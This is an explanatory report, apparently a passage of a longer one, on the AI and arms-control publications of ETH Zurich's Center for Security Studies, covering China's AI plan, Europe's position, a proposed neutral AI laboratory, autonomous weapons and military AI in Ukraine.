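# The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich on artificial intelligence, military AI and arms control

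## What is the Center for Security Studies, and what has it published on AI?

The Center for Security Studies (CSS) is a research institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal institute of technology, that works on Swiss and international security policy. Since 2014 its researchers have also written about artificial intelligence, often in short policy briefs. They have covered weapons that choose their own targets, China's plan to lead the world in AI, Europe's position in the global competition over AI, and how armed forces can integrate the technology.

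According to Wikipedia's *Center for Security Studies* article, Kurt Spillmann founded the centre in 1986 and Andreas Wenger has led it since 2002. It belongs to the Center for Comparative and International Studies, which also includes the political science chairs of ETH and the University of Zurich. In a profile for a European non-proliferation network, the centre says it does research, teaching and consulting, and calls itself a bridge between academia and practice. In 2025, the website menu on its *Publications* page listed teaching programmes ranging from a bachelor's degree in public policy to a diploma in military sciences, and separate think tank teams for Swiss and Euro-Atlantic security, defence policy and armaments, risk and resilience, and mediation.

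The CSS came to AI late, through weapons and the law that governs them. The specialities listed in the network profile fit this history. Six of the seven researchers name arms control and none names AI, though the count exaggerates the difference because a non-proliferation network attracts arms control specialists.

### The basic terms

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the CSS brief on China, Fischer (2018) defined artificial intelligence as a system's ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, while noting that no uniform definition existed. She distinguished narrow AI, which can handle one task such as translation, from general AI, which would have all human cognitive functions. She classed every application that existed in 2018 as narrow. Machine learning is a set of methods that let a system learn without explicit programming. The system works through a huge set of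 training data, picks up patterns that nobody defined beforehand, and applies them to new data.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that sorts photographs for a company can also sort drone footage for an army. This is why a security series can include a paper about Chinese industrial policy.

Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) define lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons that need no human intervention to select and engage a target. Their definition appears in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin. Any such weapon would fall under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use proportionate force. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under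 the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. Dahlmann and Dickow named the CCW as the international framework for negotiating such rules. Marcel Dickow, who headed SWP's international security division when the study came out, had earlier co-written the first CSS brief on autonomous weapons.

### A series of four-page briefs

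Most of the CSS papers on AI relevant to this report belong to one series. The English edition has been called *CSS Analyses in Security Policy* since No. 147 in 2014. Each four-page issue appears in German, French and English and contains about two thousand words by one or two named authors, a photograph and usually a map or chart. The imprint gave the frequency as two issues a month in both 2018 and 2022, but the numbering advanced by only 82 between February 2018 and April 2022, or about twenty issues a year. The centre's network profile lists the series as monthly.

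The intended readers are people who make or follow security policy, primarily in Switzerland. No. 220, Fischer's brief on China, has a box headed "consequences for Switzerland". In it she wrote that the country's technical universities and AI companies put it in a good position to shape the field, and that its politicians therefore had a duty to start an early public discussion about safe and ethical development. She also wanted them to examine how the training of foreign AI specialists, foreign investment in Swiss firms and technology transfers contribute to other countries' civilian and military AI. Some issues have no such box, including *Frankreich* (Fischer 2022), a brief on French technology policy.

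At two thousand words, a CSS Analysis has room for a judgement and the main facts behind it, but little else. The format allows quick publication. Fischer's brief on China reports official steps taken only a month before it appeared, which is much less time than a journal needs for peer review. But the brief has no footnotes or bibliography. Fischer puts the United States ahead of China in AI investment, number of companies and patents, and attributes this to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but gives no figures. A CSS Analysis is therefore decent evidence of what an informed observer thought at a certain date, and its forecasts are easy to check later. It is much weaker evidence for the facts it reports, which a careful reader has to trace to their original sources.

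The CSS also publishes a sister series, *Policy Perspectives*, which argues more strongly for a course of action. Issues open with a list of key points. In *US-China "Tech Decoupling"*, for instance, Fischer (2022) advised the Swiss government on what to do as the American and Chinese technology sectors drift apart. That issue is also four pages long, but it includes a short reading list and a source note.

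### The papers on AI

The sequence begins in November 2014 with *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Bieri and Dickow (2014) started from the legal and ethical disputes over armed drones since 2001 and asked how to handle weapons that will one day attack without human intervention.

The Center published most frequently on AI between February 2018 and October 2019. Fischer's brief on China, titled in English *Artificial Intelligence: China's High-Tech Ambitions*, appeared in February 2018. In March 2019, Fischer and Wenger (2019) proposed an international research laboratory in Switzerland. They made the same proposal in a different article, *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, which the magazine *Diplomatic Courier* published in June. Merz (2019) wrote about Europe the same month in *Europa im globalen KI-Wettlauf*. In October, the Center for Security Studies (2019) published No.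 251, by Niklas Masuhr, on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. According to its abstract, public debate focuses mainly on those weapons, but the balance of benefit and risk depends on how armed forces integrate AI into their organisation and equipment.

From 2020 on, the publications are more mixed. The catalogue of the Center for Security Studies' *CSS Policy Perspectives* includes a paper by Matthias Leese on predictive policing, the use of data analysis to direct police work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security*, Wenger and Fischer (2021) urged fellow scholars to borrow concepts from science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Matteo Bonfanti wrote the chapter *Artificial intelligence and the offense-defense balance in cyber security* in the book *Cyber Security Politics*. Fischer's later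 titles, listed on ETH Zurich's repository page *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*, deal with pandemic technology, France, and American export controls on chips.

| Date | Author | Title and place of publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Bieri and Dickow | *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Future Challenges*, CSS Analyses No. 164 | Weapons that could attack without human intervention |
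| 2017 | Haas and Fischer | *The Evolution of Targeted Killing Practices*, in *Contemporary Security Policy* | Autonomous weapons and targeted killing |
| February 2018 | Fischer | *Artificial Intelligence: China's High-Tech Ambitions*, CSS Analyses No. 220 | China's aim to lead in AI by 2030 |
| 2018 | Baezner, Maduz and Prior | *Intelligente Schutzsysteme für die Stadt der Zukunft*, CSS Analyses No. 235 | Smart protection systems for cities |
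| March 2019 | Fischer and Wenger | *Ein neutraler Hub für KI-Forschung*, Policy Perspectives 7/2 | An international AI laboratory in Switzerland |
| June 2019 | Merz | *Europa im globalen KI-Wettlauf*, CSS Analyses No. 247 | Europe in the global AI race |
| October 2019 | Masuhr | *AI in Military Enabling Applications*, CSS Analyses No. 251 | Military AI beyond autonomous weapons |
| 2020 | Leese | *Predictive Policing: Proceed, but with Care*, Policy Perspectives | Algorithms in police work and civil liberties |
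| 2020 | Fischer, Kohler and Wenger | *Technologies numériques et la crise du coronavirus*, CSS Analyses | Digital technology in the pandemic |
| March 2021 | Wenger and Fischer | *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security*, journal article | How scholars should study AI and power |
| 2022 | Bonfanti | *Artificial intelligence and the offense-defense balance in cyber security*, book chapter | AI in cyber attack and defence |
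| April 2022 | Fischer | *Frankreich: Europas Vorreiter in der Tech-Geopolitik*, CSS Analyses No. 302 | French technology policy, AI included |
| September 2022 | Fischer | *US-China "Tech Decoupling": A Swiss Perspective*, Policy Perspectives 10/10 | The separation of two technology sectors |
| 2023 | Fischer | *Silicon Curtain*, in *Strategic Trends 2023* | US export controls against China's chip sector |

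The fourteen titles selected here include four briefs with AI in the title, all from 2018 and 2019. Later briefs treat AI as one technology among several, and the two later titles that name AI are academic pieces. Fourteen titles are too few to prove that the Center for Security Studies lost interest in AI, because ETH's repository has 333 entries for its *CSS Analyses in Security Policy* and another 88 for its *Policy Perspectives*.

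There are also signs of the opposite. Dominika Kunertova joined in June 2020 to work on emerging technologies and military robotics, and by 2025 the centre's website had a theme called "Cyberdefense, Space and AI". Doctoral research also continued. The University of Zurich's page on Jennifer Victoria Scurrell describes her as a CSS doctoral candidate working on influence operations that use AI. A profile by the Schauspielhaus theatre in Zurich dates her ETH doctorate to March 2026 and gives its subject as the influence of chatbots on human opinions and behaviour in groups.

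### Sophie-Charlotte Fischer

Fischer's name is on eight of the fourteen titles. According to an undated biography from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, she studied liberal arts in Maastricht and international security at Sciences Po in Paris, then worked for the Asia-Pacific office of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and for the NATO Defense College. While writing her doctoral dissertation in Zurich, she was also an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

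According to the author's note in the 2018 brief, her dissertation covered the role of private companies in developing new dual-use technologies, models for regulating military uses of AI, and the strategic development of AI in China and the United States. Much of her later work also deals with the role of private companies. In the brief on China, companies hold the technology that governments want. In their paper, she and Wenger argue that companies have drawn in so much talent, data and computing power that public research is falling behind, and the laboratory they propose is partly meant to remedy that.

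By April 2022 Fischer was a senior researcher in the centre's Swiss and Euro-Atlantic security team, and her subject had widened from AI to the contest over technology in general. She still wanted neutral Switzerland to host international work on technology. In 2019 she and Wenger had proposed an AI laboratory open to all states, and in 2022 she proposed joint American and Chinese technology projects on problems such as food and water shortages.

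### A study for the Swiss government

Swiss federal officials were among the readers of these papers. In December 2019 a project group of twelve officials from the departments of defence, foreign affairs and finance completed a technical report on AI in cybersecurity and security policy. The defence department (VBS) published it as *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit und Sicherheitspolitik* (2019). On its second page the group listed two studies it had commissioned, both from April 2019. One came from EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the other was a CSS study of AI, technological change and national and international security policy, which the group marked "not published, not public".

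But it named the three papers the CSS had based the study on: Fischer's brief on China, the Fischer and Wenger proposal, and the brief by Baezner, Maduz and Prior on protection systems for cities. Merz's and Masuhr's briefs came out too late to be included.

Some of the CSS wording reached the final text. The first key point in the March 2019 paper by Fischer and Wenger is that "State actors increasingly view AI as a strategic resource" and try to influence both innovation and the spread of the technology. The VBS group made the same two statements in its chapter on foreign policy, in the same order and in nearly the same words. According to both texts, the big technology companies also lead in knowledge, data and applications. Both mention a first-mover advantage, but Fischer and Wenger feared that states and companies in a hurry would deploy immature systems and cause accidents, whereas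 the officials worried about pressure on rival armed forces and a faster arms build-up.

The overlap is good evidence that the officials, or whoever drafted for them, worked with CSS text, but it is no evidence that the centre changed Swiss policy. Because the study is not public, outsiders cannot tell which of its recommendations the group left out.

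## What did the CSS conclude about China's AI ambitions and Europe's response?

In February 2018 Fischer judged that the United States still led in AI, but that its lead was shrinking and China had the means to overtake it. In June 2019 Merz judged that Europe would struggle to match either country commercially and should specialise in well-regulated AI. Between the two briefs, Fischer and Wenger proposed a Swiss laboratory open to every state.

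In December 2026 the United States is still ahead of China in AI. The strongest models on the market come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### The plan of July 2017

According to Fischer, the wake-up call for China's leaders came in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol. Experts had thought a program that good was still years away. Fischer probably overstated the match's influence. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists a Chinese government internet strategy from July 2015 that already included AI, and a three-year AI plan from May 2016. Officials can hardly have drafted that plan from scratch in the two months after the match.

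In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Fischer summarized it as three steps, each comparing China with the United States. The English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, is worded more cautiously than Fischer's summary.

| Deadline | Fischer's summary | The State Council's aim, as translated by DigiChina | Target for the core AI industry |
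|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Catch up with the United States | Technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Overtake the United States | A world-leading level in "some technologies and applications" | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world | World-leading theory, technology and applications, with China as the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

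Fischer summarizes the last step fairly, but not the first two. The State Council did not mention the United States in any of the three steps, and for 2025 it promised leadership only in some areas. Merz repeated Fischer's error in another CSS Analysis a year later and referred readers to her brief.

Two of the deadlines have now passed, and whether China met its 2025 goal depends on how the goal is worded. China missed the goal as Fischer summarized it, because its companies did not overtake the American ones. But there is a good case that it met the goal in the actual plan, since Chinese companies had released the leading open-weight models by then. The 2030 goal is still open.

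Fischer found the plan's goals ambitious but its methods vague, and thought its main purpose was to show that AI was a priority for the top leadership.

### The first measures

She argued that half a year later, Beijing had shown that the plan was no "paper tiger". In October 2017 the science ministry invited bids for 13 "transformative" technology projects, to be finished by 2021 with preferential state funding. One was a chip that had to outperform a product of the American chipmaker Nvidia. In November the government named a "national AI team" of four companies: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech recognition firm iFlytek.

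In December the industry ministry followed with an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that set four tasks. The first was to develop products in eight fields, including networked vehicles, service robots, medical imaging and face recognition. The second was to improve the technical base, above all sensors, chips and open-source software. The third was to bring AI into factories, and the fourth was to provide support such as training data, standards and cybersecurity.

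Fischer's case would have been stronger with the ministry's numerical targets, which she left out. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), officials wanted face recognition to be more than 90 per cent accurate in complex scenes by 2020, and translation between Chinese and English to be more than 85 per cent accurate. They also wanted a training chip capable of 128 trillion operations a second, with more than one trillion per watt. Nvidia's best chip of 2017, the V100, reached about 125 trillion on 300 watts. So the ministry wanted Nvidia's speed at less than half the power within three years.

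The analysts at New America were less impressed by this activity and argued that the government was following a trend that private companies had started. Each member of the national team received a field it already worked in: Baidu got autonomous vehicles, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. Fischer also counted a planned AI campus in Beijing with room for 400 companies, but the analysts saw no major resources behind it. They recalled that earlier national pushes, for the "internet of things" in 2008 and for big data in 2013, had petered out.

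Later events support the analysts on this point. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI are among the best-known Chinese developers of 2026, and none existed when Fischer wrote. Of the four national champions, only Alibaba is comparably well known. Fischer was right that China would follow through, but the state was poor at predicting which companies would matter.

### China's advantages and weaknesses

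Fischer gave most weight to military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2013 to pool civilian and military science and technology. She thought it could give China an important advantage over the United States, where companies follow the market and keep more distance from the government's strategic aims. The State Council included the same idea in the 2017 plan, and three Chinese army organisations sat in the office that coordinated the plan's implementation, as New America reported. Fusion has not put Chinese companies ahead in building models. Its value to the armed forces is still unclear because it is much harder to judge from outside.

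China also benefited from abundant data and weak regulation. It had more internet and smartphone users than any other country and protected their data poorly. Few rules and, in Fischer's view, fewer ethical scruples had turned Chinese society into a huge test laboratory. Her main example was public security, where millions of surveillance cameras already used face recognition. She also cited political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's warning that this "digital Leninism" could spread abroad.

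This judgement fits the AI of 2018 better than the AI of today. Pictures of a billion people are very useful for training face recognition, but language models learn mainly from text, much of it from the open web. China also regulates AI more than it did in 2018. A law on personal data took effect in November 2021, and rules for generative AI followed in August 2023.

Fischer named two weaknesses that the State Council itself had admitted, a lack of high-end chips and a shortage of talent. The talent shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from staying within months of American ones. The lack of chips is still a problem, mostly because of manufacturing. In August 2019 Huawei presented the Ascend 910, a chip twice as fast as the ministry had asked for. But the Taiwanese company TSMC made it, and in 2020 new American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

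### Washington's answer

Fischer criticised the United States for trying to slow China down instead of building on its own strengths. The Obama administration had published an AI research strategy in 2016, which the Trump administration archived soon after taking office. The White House science office had shrunk to a quarter of its former staff, and a restrictive immigration policy made it harder to recruit talent. Meanwhile, Congress was working on closer screening of foreign investment, which became law in August 2018. Fischer wrote that China might profit in the long run from the lack of an American strategy.

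This was a fair description of early 2018, but it soon went out of date. President Trump signed an order creating an "American AI Initiative" in February 2019, and his second administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race* in July 2025. The prediction held up less well. American companies kept their lead through the years when the federal government had little AI strategy, which suggests that a government plan mattered less than Fischer thought. She gave a better explanation in the same brief when she credited the American lead largely to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook.

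She also doubted that any government could keep AI to itself, because talent and capital move, researchers publish their results and the technology is intangible. Chips are tangible, however, and from October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The first rules had gaps. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the limits, and the United States closed that gap only in October 2023. V3 became the basis of R1, the cheap and capable model that alarmed American observers in January 2025.

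Many took R1 as proof that export controls had failed and that clever engineering could make up for scarce chips. A year later, a commentary in Just Security disputed this, arguing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" but also on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### The dispute over distillation

In 2018 Fischer counted openly published research among China's advantages, because Chinese laboratories could build on everyone else's progress. Since then, the leading American companies have become much more secretive about how they build their best models. But they sell access to these models, and a customer who asks enough questions can use the answers to train another model.

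Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six companies, among them Alibaba and DeepSeek, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accepted that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

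TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations in the spring, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

The accusers have an interest in the charge, since American companies want protection from cheaper rivals and a government that has restricted chip exports would rather attribute Chinese success to copying than to a failure of its policy. Still, the reported numbers of accounts and exchanges are specific enough to make large-scale distillation very likely. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who now heads the White House science office, expects distilled models to lose ground as American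 companies get better at detecting the practice. If they do, Chinese companies were more dependent on distillation than they looked. If Chinese models stay some months behind, the companies' own engineering was real and the chip controls have delayed China less than Washington hoped.

Fischer's point about the intangible nature of AI has held up well. She never gave a measure of the American lead, so it is impossible to say whether it is smaller than in 2018.

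### Merz on Europe

Merz found the European Union far behind the United States in investment, number of AI companies, patents and the commercial use of research. European companies also had less data to work with because Europe's data was split among many countries. Europe could keep up only in research and teaching. In 2017, European authors wrote 28 per cent of the AI papers in the Scopus database, compared with 25 per cent for China and 17 per cent for the United States. However, a count of papers is a weak measure of research strength. Merz also found that Europe was losing talent to competitors abroad. One example is AlphaGo, which Fischer credited with alerting Beijing to AI's importance and which came from a London company that Google had bought in 2014.

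The European Commission wanted to raise public and private investment by at least 20 billion euros in total by the end of 2020. France promised 1.5 billion by 2022, and Germany promised 3 billion by the end of 2025 along with at least 100 new professorships. Merz thought this money might at best stop the gap in industry and data from growing.

He argued that American companies put the market before ethics and privacy and that the Chinese state had other values, which left Europe an opening to offer "human-centred AI" that was transparent, explainable and careful with personal data. He thought the French and German strategies were heading in the right direction. But he conceded that the American and Chinese models would probably do better in the short term, and he left open whether the European one could survive the competition.

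The brief's pessimism was justified, since no European company makes one of the strongest models in 2026. The idea that Europe could find a niche in strictly regulated AI is more doubtful. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Merz offered no evidence that customers would choose AI because it came from a strictly regulated place. The Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so compliance does not set European companies apart. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to make things easier for business, which would be surprising if regulation were a selling point.

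### The neutral laboratory

Fischer and Wenger did not want a better place in the race for anyone. They wanted an institution that would show AI "need not be a zero-sum game". Their hub would have four functions:

- basic research by leading scientists from all over the world, including on alternatives to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress
- study of technical and social risks, with help from the humanities and social sciences
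- advice on norms and good practice
- training for master's and doctoral students, who would carry what they learned into other organisations

The model for the hub was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Membership would be open to all states, but a "coalition of the willing" from several regions would start the hub. Members would pay according to their means, partly in kind, and would share the results and the computing infrastructure. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the hub could be independent and still report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

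Fischer and Wenger considered Switzerland a suitable host because it is neutral and stable, has a UN seat in Geneva and does not belong to the EU. They also pointed to its technical universities, as Fischer had in 2018, and to its efforts to keep military research out of CERN, which they said made it a more credible host for a peaceful laboratory.

The CERN comparison is also the proposal's weakest point. Particle physics today has few direct military uses, whereas basic AI research is dual-use almost from the start. A year earlier, Fischer had described how China benefits from openly published research and uses military-civil fusion to transfer civilian results to the army. A hub that shared its findings with every member would aid that process. The United States would have had good reason to stay out, and without either great power the hub could do little to calm their rivalry.

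The other difficulty is money. Fischer and Wenger named no budget. A later European plan, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, asked for 35 billion euros over three years to secure competitive computing power and limited partnerships outside the EU to like-minded countries. Both difficulties apply mainly to the first of the four functions. Work on risks, norms and training is far cheaper, and rival states could share much of it without arming each other.

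A rival Swiss proposal from October 2019 avoided most of these problems. *Making Sense of AI*, published by the foreign policy think tank foraus, proposed a UN body modelled on the climate panel IPCC. Scientists nominated by governments would report regularly on AI, and the body would not need a supercomputer. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI that is much closer to this proposal than to the hub.

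The Swiss government never built the hub. The VBS report of 2019 cited the proposal when it called the link between science and diplomacy a promising instrument, but its foreign policy recommendations did not include a laboratory. The closest equivalent is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which the foreign ministry, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. According to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), the network gives researchers, especially in developing countries, access to two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its first three pilot projects, with the organisation Data Science Africa, were meant to help farmers cope with climate change.

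ICAIN shares a motive with the hub. Katharina Frey of the foreign ministry told Swissinfo that only a handful of companies in the world can develop large models, and Fischer and Wenger had made a similar complaint in 2019. People have called ICAIN a "CERN for AI", as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) noted, but it is a decentralised network without a central laboratory. The founding members listed by ETH Zurich (2024) are Swiss, European and African. There is no sign that ICAIN grew out of the CSS paper. Its purpose is narrower, to spread computing power to those who lack it, and it does not address the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

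## What does AI change in military operations, according to the CSS?

In 2014, Bieri and Dickow expected armed forces to leave more and more decisions to machines, because remote control is slow and easy to disrupt. In 2019, Masuhr examined less visible uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, training and supply, and argued that their value depends on how well armed forces integrate them. Since then, the war in Ukraine and an American strike on an Iranian school have tested both arguments.

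### Why armed forces want autonomy

Bieri and Dickow gave four reasons. First, a remotely piloted aircraft depends on its radio link. An enemy can jam or manipulate the link, or use its signals to locate the aircraft. The link also takes up so much satellite bandwidth that Western forces had come to depend on commercial providers. Second, long-distance control involves a delay of up to several seconds. Third, machines were expected to react faster and more consistently. Fourth, an aircraft would perform better without human limits such as stress.

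The CSS expected AI to change air operations first, because aircraft meet few obstacles. Robots on the ground still had trouble moving about and handling objects, especially in cities.

The delay hardly matters for a slow surveillance drone, but it could be fatal in air combat. Suppose a remote pilot's command reaches the aircraft two seconds after the camera takes the picture the pilot is reacting to. An opponent flying at 250 metres a second has moved 500 metres by then. Software could correct for that if the opponent kept flying straight. But if the opponent starts a hard turn at six times the force of gravity just after the picture, it will be almost 120 metres from the predicted spot, and a fighter is only about 15 metres long. For a pilot in the cockpit who reacts within half a second, the error is only about seven metres, because the error grows with the square of the delay.

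A computer on board avoids the delay, and Bieri and Dickow were right that machines would become good at dogfighting. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, although the simulation gave the AI perfect information about its opponent. In 2023 AI software flew a converted F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board.

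However, the delay only justifies letting the machine fly and evade, since a person can still choose the target before the fight begins. Jamming is a stronger argument for full autonomy, because an aircraft that loses its link must either abandon its mission or decide alone. But the war in Ukraine has produced simpler answers that still leave the choice of target to a person. Since 2024 both sides have flown attack drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Other drones lock onto a target the operator has picked and steer themselves for the last stretch. The bandwidth problem has also eased since 2014, because companies such as SpaceX have launched thousands of communications satellites.

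### Targeted killing

Three years after that brief, Haas and Fischer asked what autonomous aircraft would do to targeted killing, the deliberate killing of a chosen individual. The United States had used it since 2001, mainly against suspected terrorists. They argued that autonomous weapons, combined with the way advanced Western armed forces already thought about war, could spread the practice beyond counter-terrorism and even to conflicts between states, which would further weaken the norms on the use of force. They doubted that international regulation would prevent this. They thought tight control from the top might soften the effect, but saw early signs that the first Trump administration was loosening it.

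Bieri and Dickow noted that the armed drones of 2014 were slow and defenceless, so a country could use them only where it already controlled the sky. An aircraft able to get past air defences would put the leaders of a hostile state within reach.

Targeted killing did spread to conflicts between states, but autonomous aircraft did not cause this. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad with a remotely piloted drone, and in June 2025 Israel killed senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists in air strikes. Haas and Fischer were right to worry about the norm against such killings, but it eroded without the new technology.

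### The person who approves

Bieri and Dickow doubted that the usual safeguard in 2014, requiring a person's clear consent before a machine used force, was enough. They wrote that the operator "essentially perceives the world through the eyes of the assistance system" and cannot work out in real time why an algorithm suggests an action.

For example, software might mark a building as a command post. The operator sees the mark on a map and perhaps a picture selected by the same software. Approval is a formality unless the operator also has information from another source, and enough time to examine it, to be able to reject the suggestion. Bieri and Dickow also feared that killing remotely by confirming a suggestion would create emotional distance, and that governments would resort to force more easily.

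They were writing about armed robots, but the same problem arises with decision support systems, software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. Unlike an autonomous weapon, such a system only makes suggestions, but in practice this difference matters only to the extent that the person is able to disagree.

Armed forces still have good reasons to want such systems. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders who run whole campaigns have to combine a lot of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions. They warned that enthusiasm for the software must come with an understanding of its limits.

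Some experimental evidence suggests that AI helps with intelligence analysis. The intelligence research centre at the German armed forces' university in Munich gave two groups the same kind of realistic analysis task, one with AI support and one without. According to CISS's *New paper on the use of AI in military intelligence* (2025), the group with AI did significantly better under time pressure, though the benefit did not hold under all conditions. Because such an exercise measures the quality of the analysis, it cannot show how people behave when a wrong answer kills someone and they already have another target to deal with.

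### Masuhr's alternative to the debate on autonomous weapons

Masuhr's brief covers what its English title calls "enabling applications" (uses that support combat without firing a weapon) rather than autonomous weapons. In *KI und «Big Data» als militärische Befähigungstechnologie*, Masuhr (2023) summarized the brief for *stratos*, the Swiss armed forces' military science journal, and compared it with the first year of the war in Ukraine.

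| Area | Possible benefits | Risks | Masuhr's observations from Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic decisions | Faster and more precise assessments; less influence of emotion and prejudice | Faster decisions that make a crisis less stable; prejudice built into algorithms; a shift of power within the state | Simulations helped to plan counter-offensives, but politicians still had to believe the intelligence |
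| Training and organisation | Personal and more quickly updated training; more realistic exercises | Too much faith in AI results; a military caste system of specialists and others | Large numbers of technically skilled soldiers, including reservists |
| Operations | Efficient use of data from many sources; less staff work; fewer soldiers at risk in supply convoys | Dependence on systems that troops cannot replace in the field; missing reserves; less strategic stability | The combination of civilian and military data became a central strength |

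Several of the risks come directly from the benefits. If software predicts how much ammunition a unit will need, the army can keep smaller stocks and save money. But when the prediction is wrong or an attack cuts the supply line, the unit has no reserve. Similarly, a government that gets assessments faster may feel it has to act faster, which is dangerous in a crisis.

The brief's main strength is that Masuhr sorted his material by task rather than by technology. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) makes the more radical argument that nobody should discuss or regulate military AI as such, because the term covers too many different systems. A program that orders spare parts may use similar methods to one that proposes targets, but its mistakes usually only waste money, while a mistake in proposing targets may kill people. The brief leaves out autonomous weapons, which is a weakness because they are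 hard to separate from other military software. Software that merges sensor data for a general overview, for example, can also produce a list of targets.

### Lessons from Ukraine

Masuhr found the clearest gains in data handling. Ukrainian troops used a cloud-based map called Delta, which combined information from civilian and military sensors. They also had an encrypted messenger, an offline map and an app for directing artillery. Ukrainians had developed many of these programs after Russia's first attacks in 2014 and 2015. The American company Palantir supplied methods for combining data, which it had originally designed for Afghanistan. Together these tools gave Ukraine a cheap version of the networked warfare that the Pentagon had pursued since the 1990s.

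Before Russia invaded Ukraine, publicly available commercial satellite images showed the Russian build-up, and American and British officials warned of an attack, but the Ukrainian government and several Western European ones remained unconvinced for a long time. Masuhr thought machine learning was unlikely to overcome the domestic, diplomatic and economic interests behind such judgements. He was more positive about using it for narrower problems. Models that calculated ammunition use and supply helped Ukraine plan its successful offensives around Kherson and Kupiansk in autumn 2022.

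The effect on command was mixed. Western armies teach mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. A shared digital map can support this by showing junior officers what is happening around them, but it also allows a distant general to direct every platoon. Masuhr found many reports from the early months of the technology supporting mission command, mostly among officers with Western training. During the defence of Bakhmut in the winter of 2022–23, reports increased of officers with a Soviet background using it to control their subordinates more tightly. These opposite effects are good evidence for his claim that organisation matters as much as technology.

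For training, he relied on a press report that learning software had cut a US Army course on recovering wounded soldiers from twelve hours to six. He added that field practice would not shrink as much.

Masuhr was cautious about drawing conclusions from the war. An edited video of a successful strike does not show how much ammunition it took or what the attackers lost, and companies profit when their products look successful. Ukraine also depended on American reconnaissance and on private firms such as SpaceX, which restricted the use of its Starlink internet service for drones in early 2023. Masuhr doubted that Ukraine's own technical talent would be enough without this help. The risk of this dependence became clear in March 2025, when Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. Switzerland has no comparable ally to supply it with data, so it can copy Ukraine's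 apps more easily than it can achieve the same results with them.

Other CSS researchers came to similar conclusions about drones. Kunertova (2023) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that their effect depends on the circumstances of the fighting. In a paper on European armed forces, Kunertova advised governments to plan drones and defences against drones together. The CSS's *Learning from the Ukrainian Battlefield* warned that drones are no panacea and stressed the central importance of skilled people. Capaul, in *Drohnenkriegsführung im Ukrainekrieg*, recommended that Western forces start early and develop their capabilities step by step, since each new drone soon meets a countermeasure.

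Predictions about Russia show how hard it is to judge military technology from the most advanced projects. *Great Powers' Military Robotics*, published in the same issue of *stratos* as Masuhr's article, described a Russian aim to replace about 30 per cent of human forces with robots. It found little sign of this in Ukraine and placed Russia far behind the United States and China, but allowed that Russia might compete in simple tactical drones. That exception proved more important than the ranking. By September 2025 Russia could launch about 800 long-range drones and decoys in a single night, according to Ukraine's air force. Most were cheap, flew to fixed coordinates and had little need for AI.

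### The school in Minab

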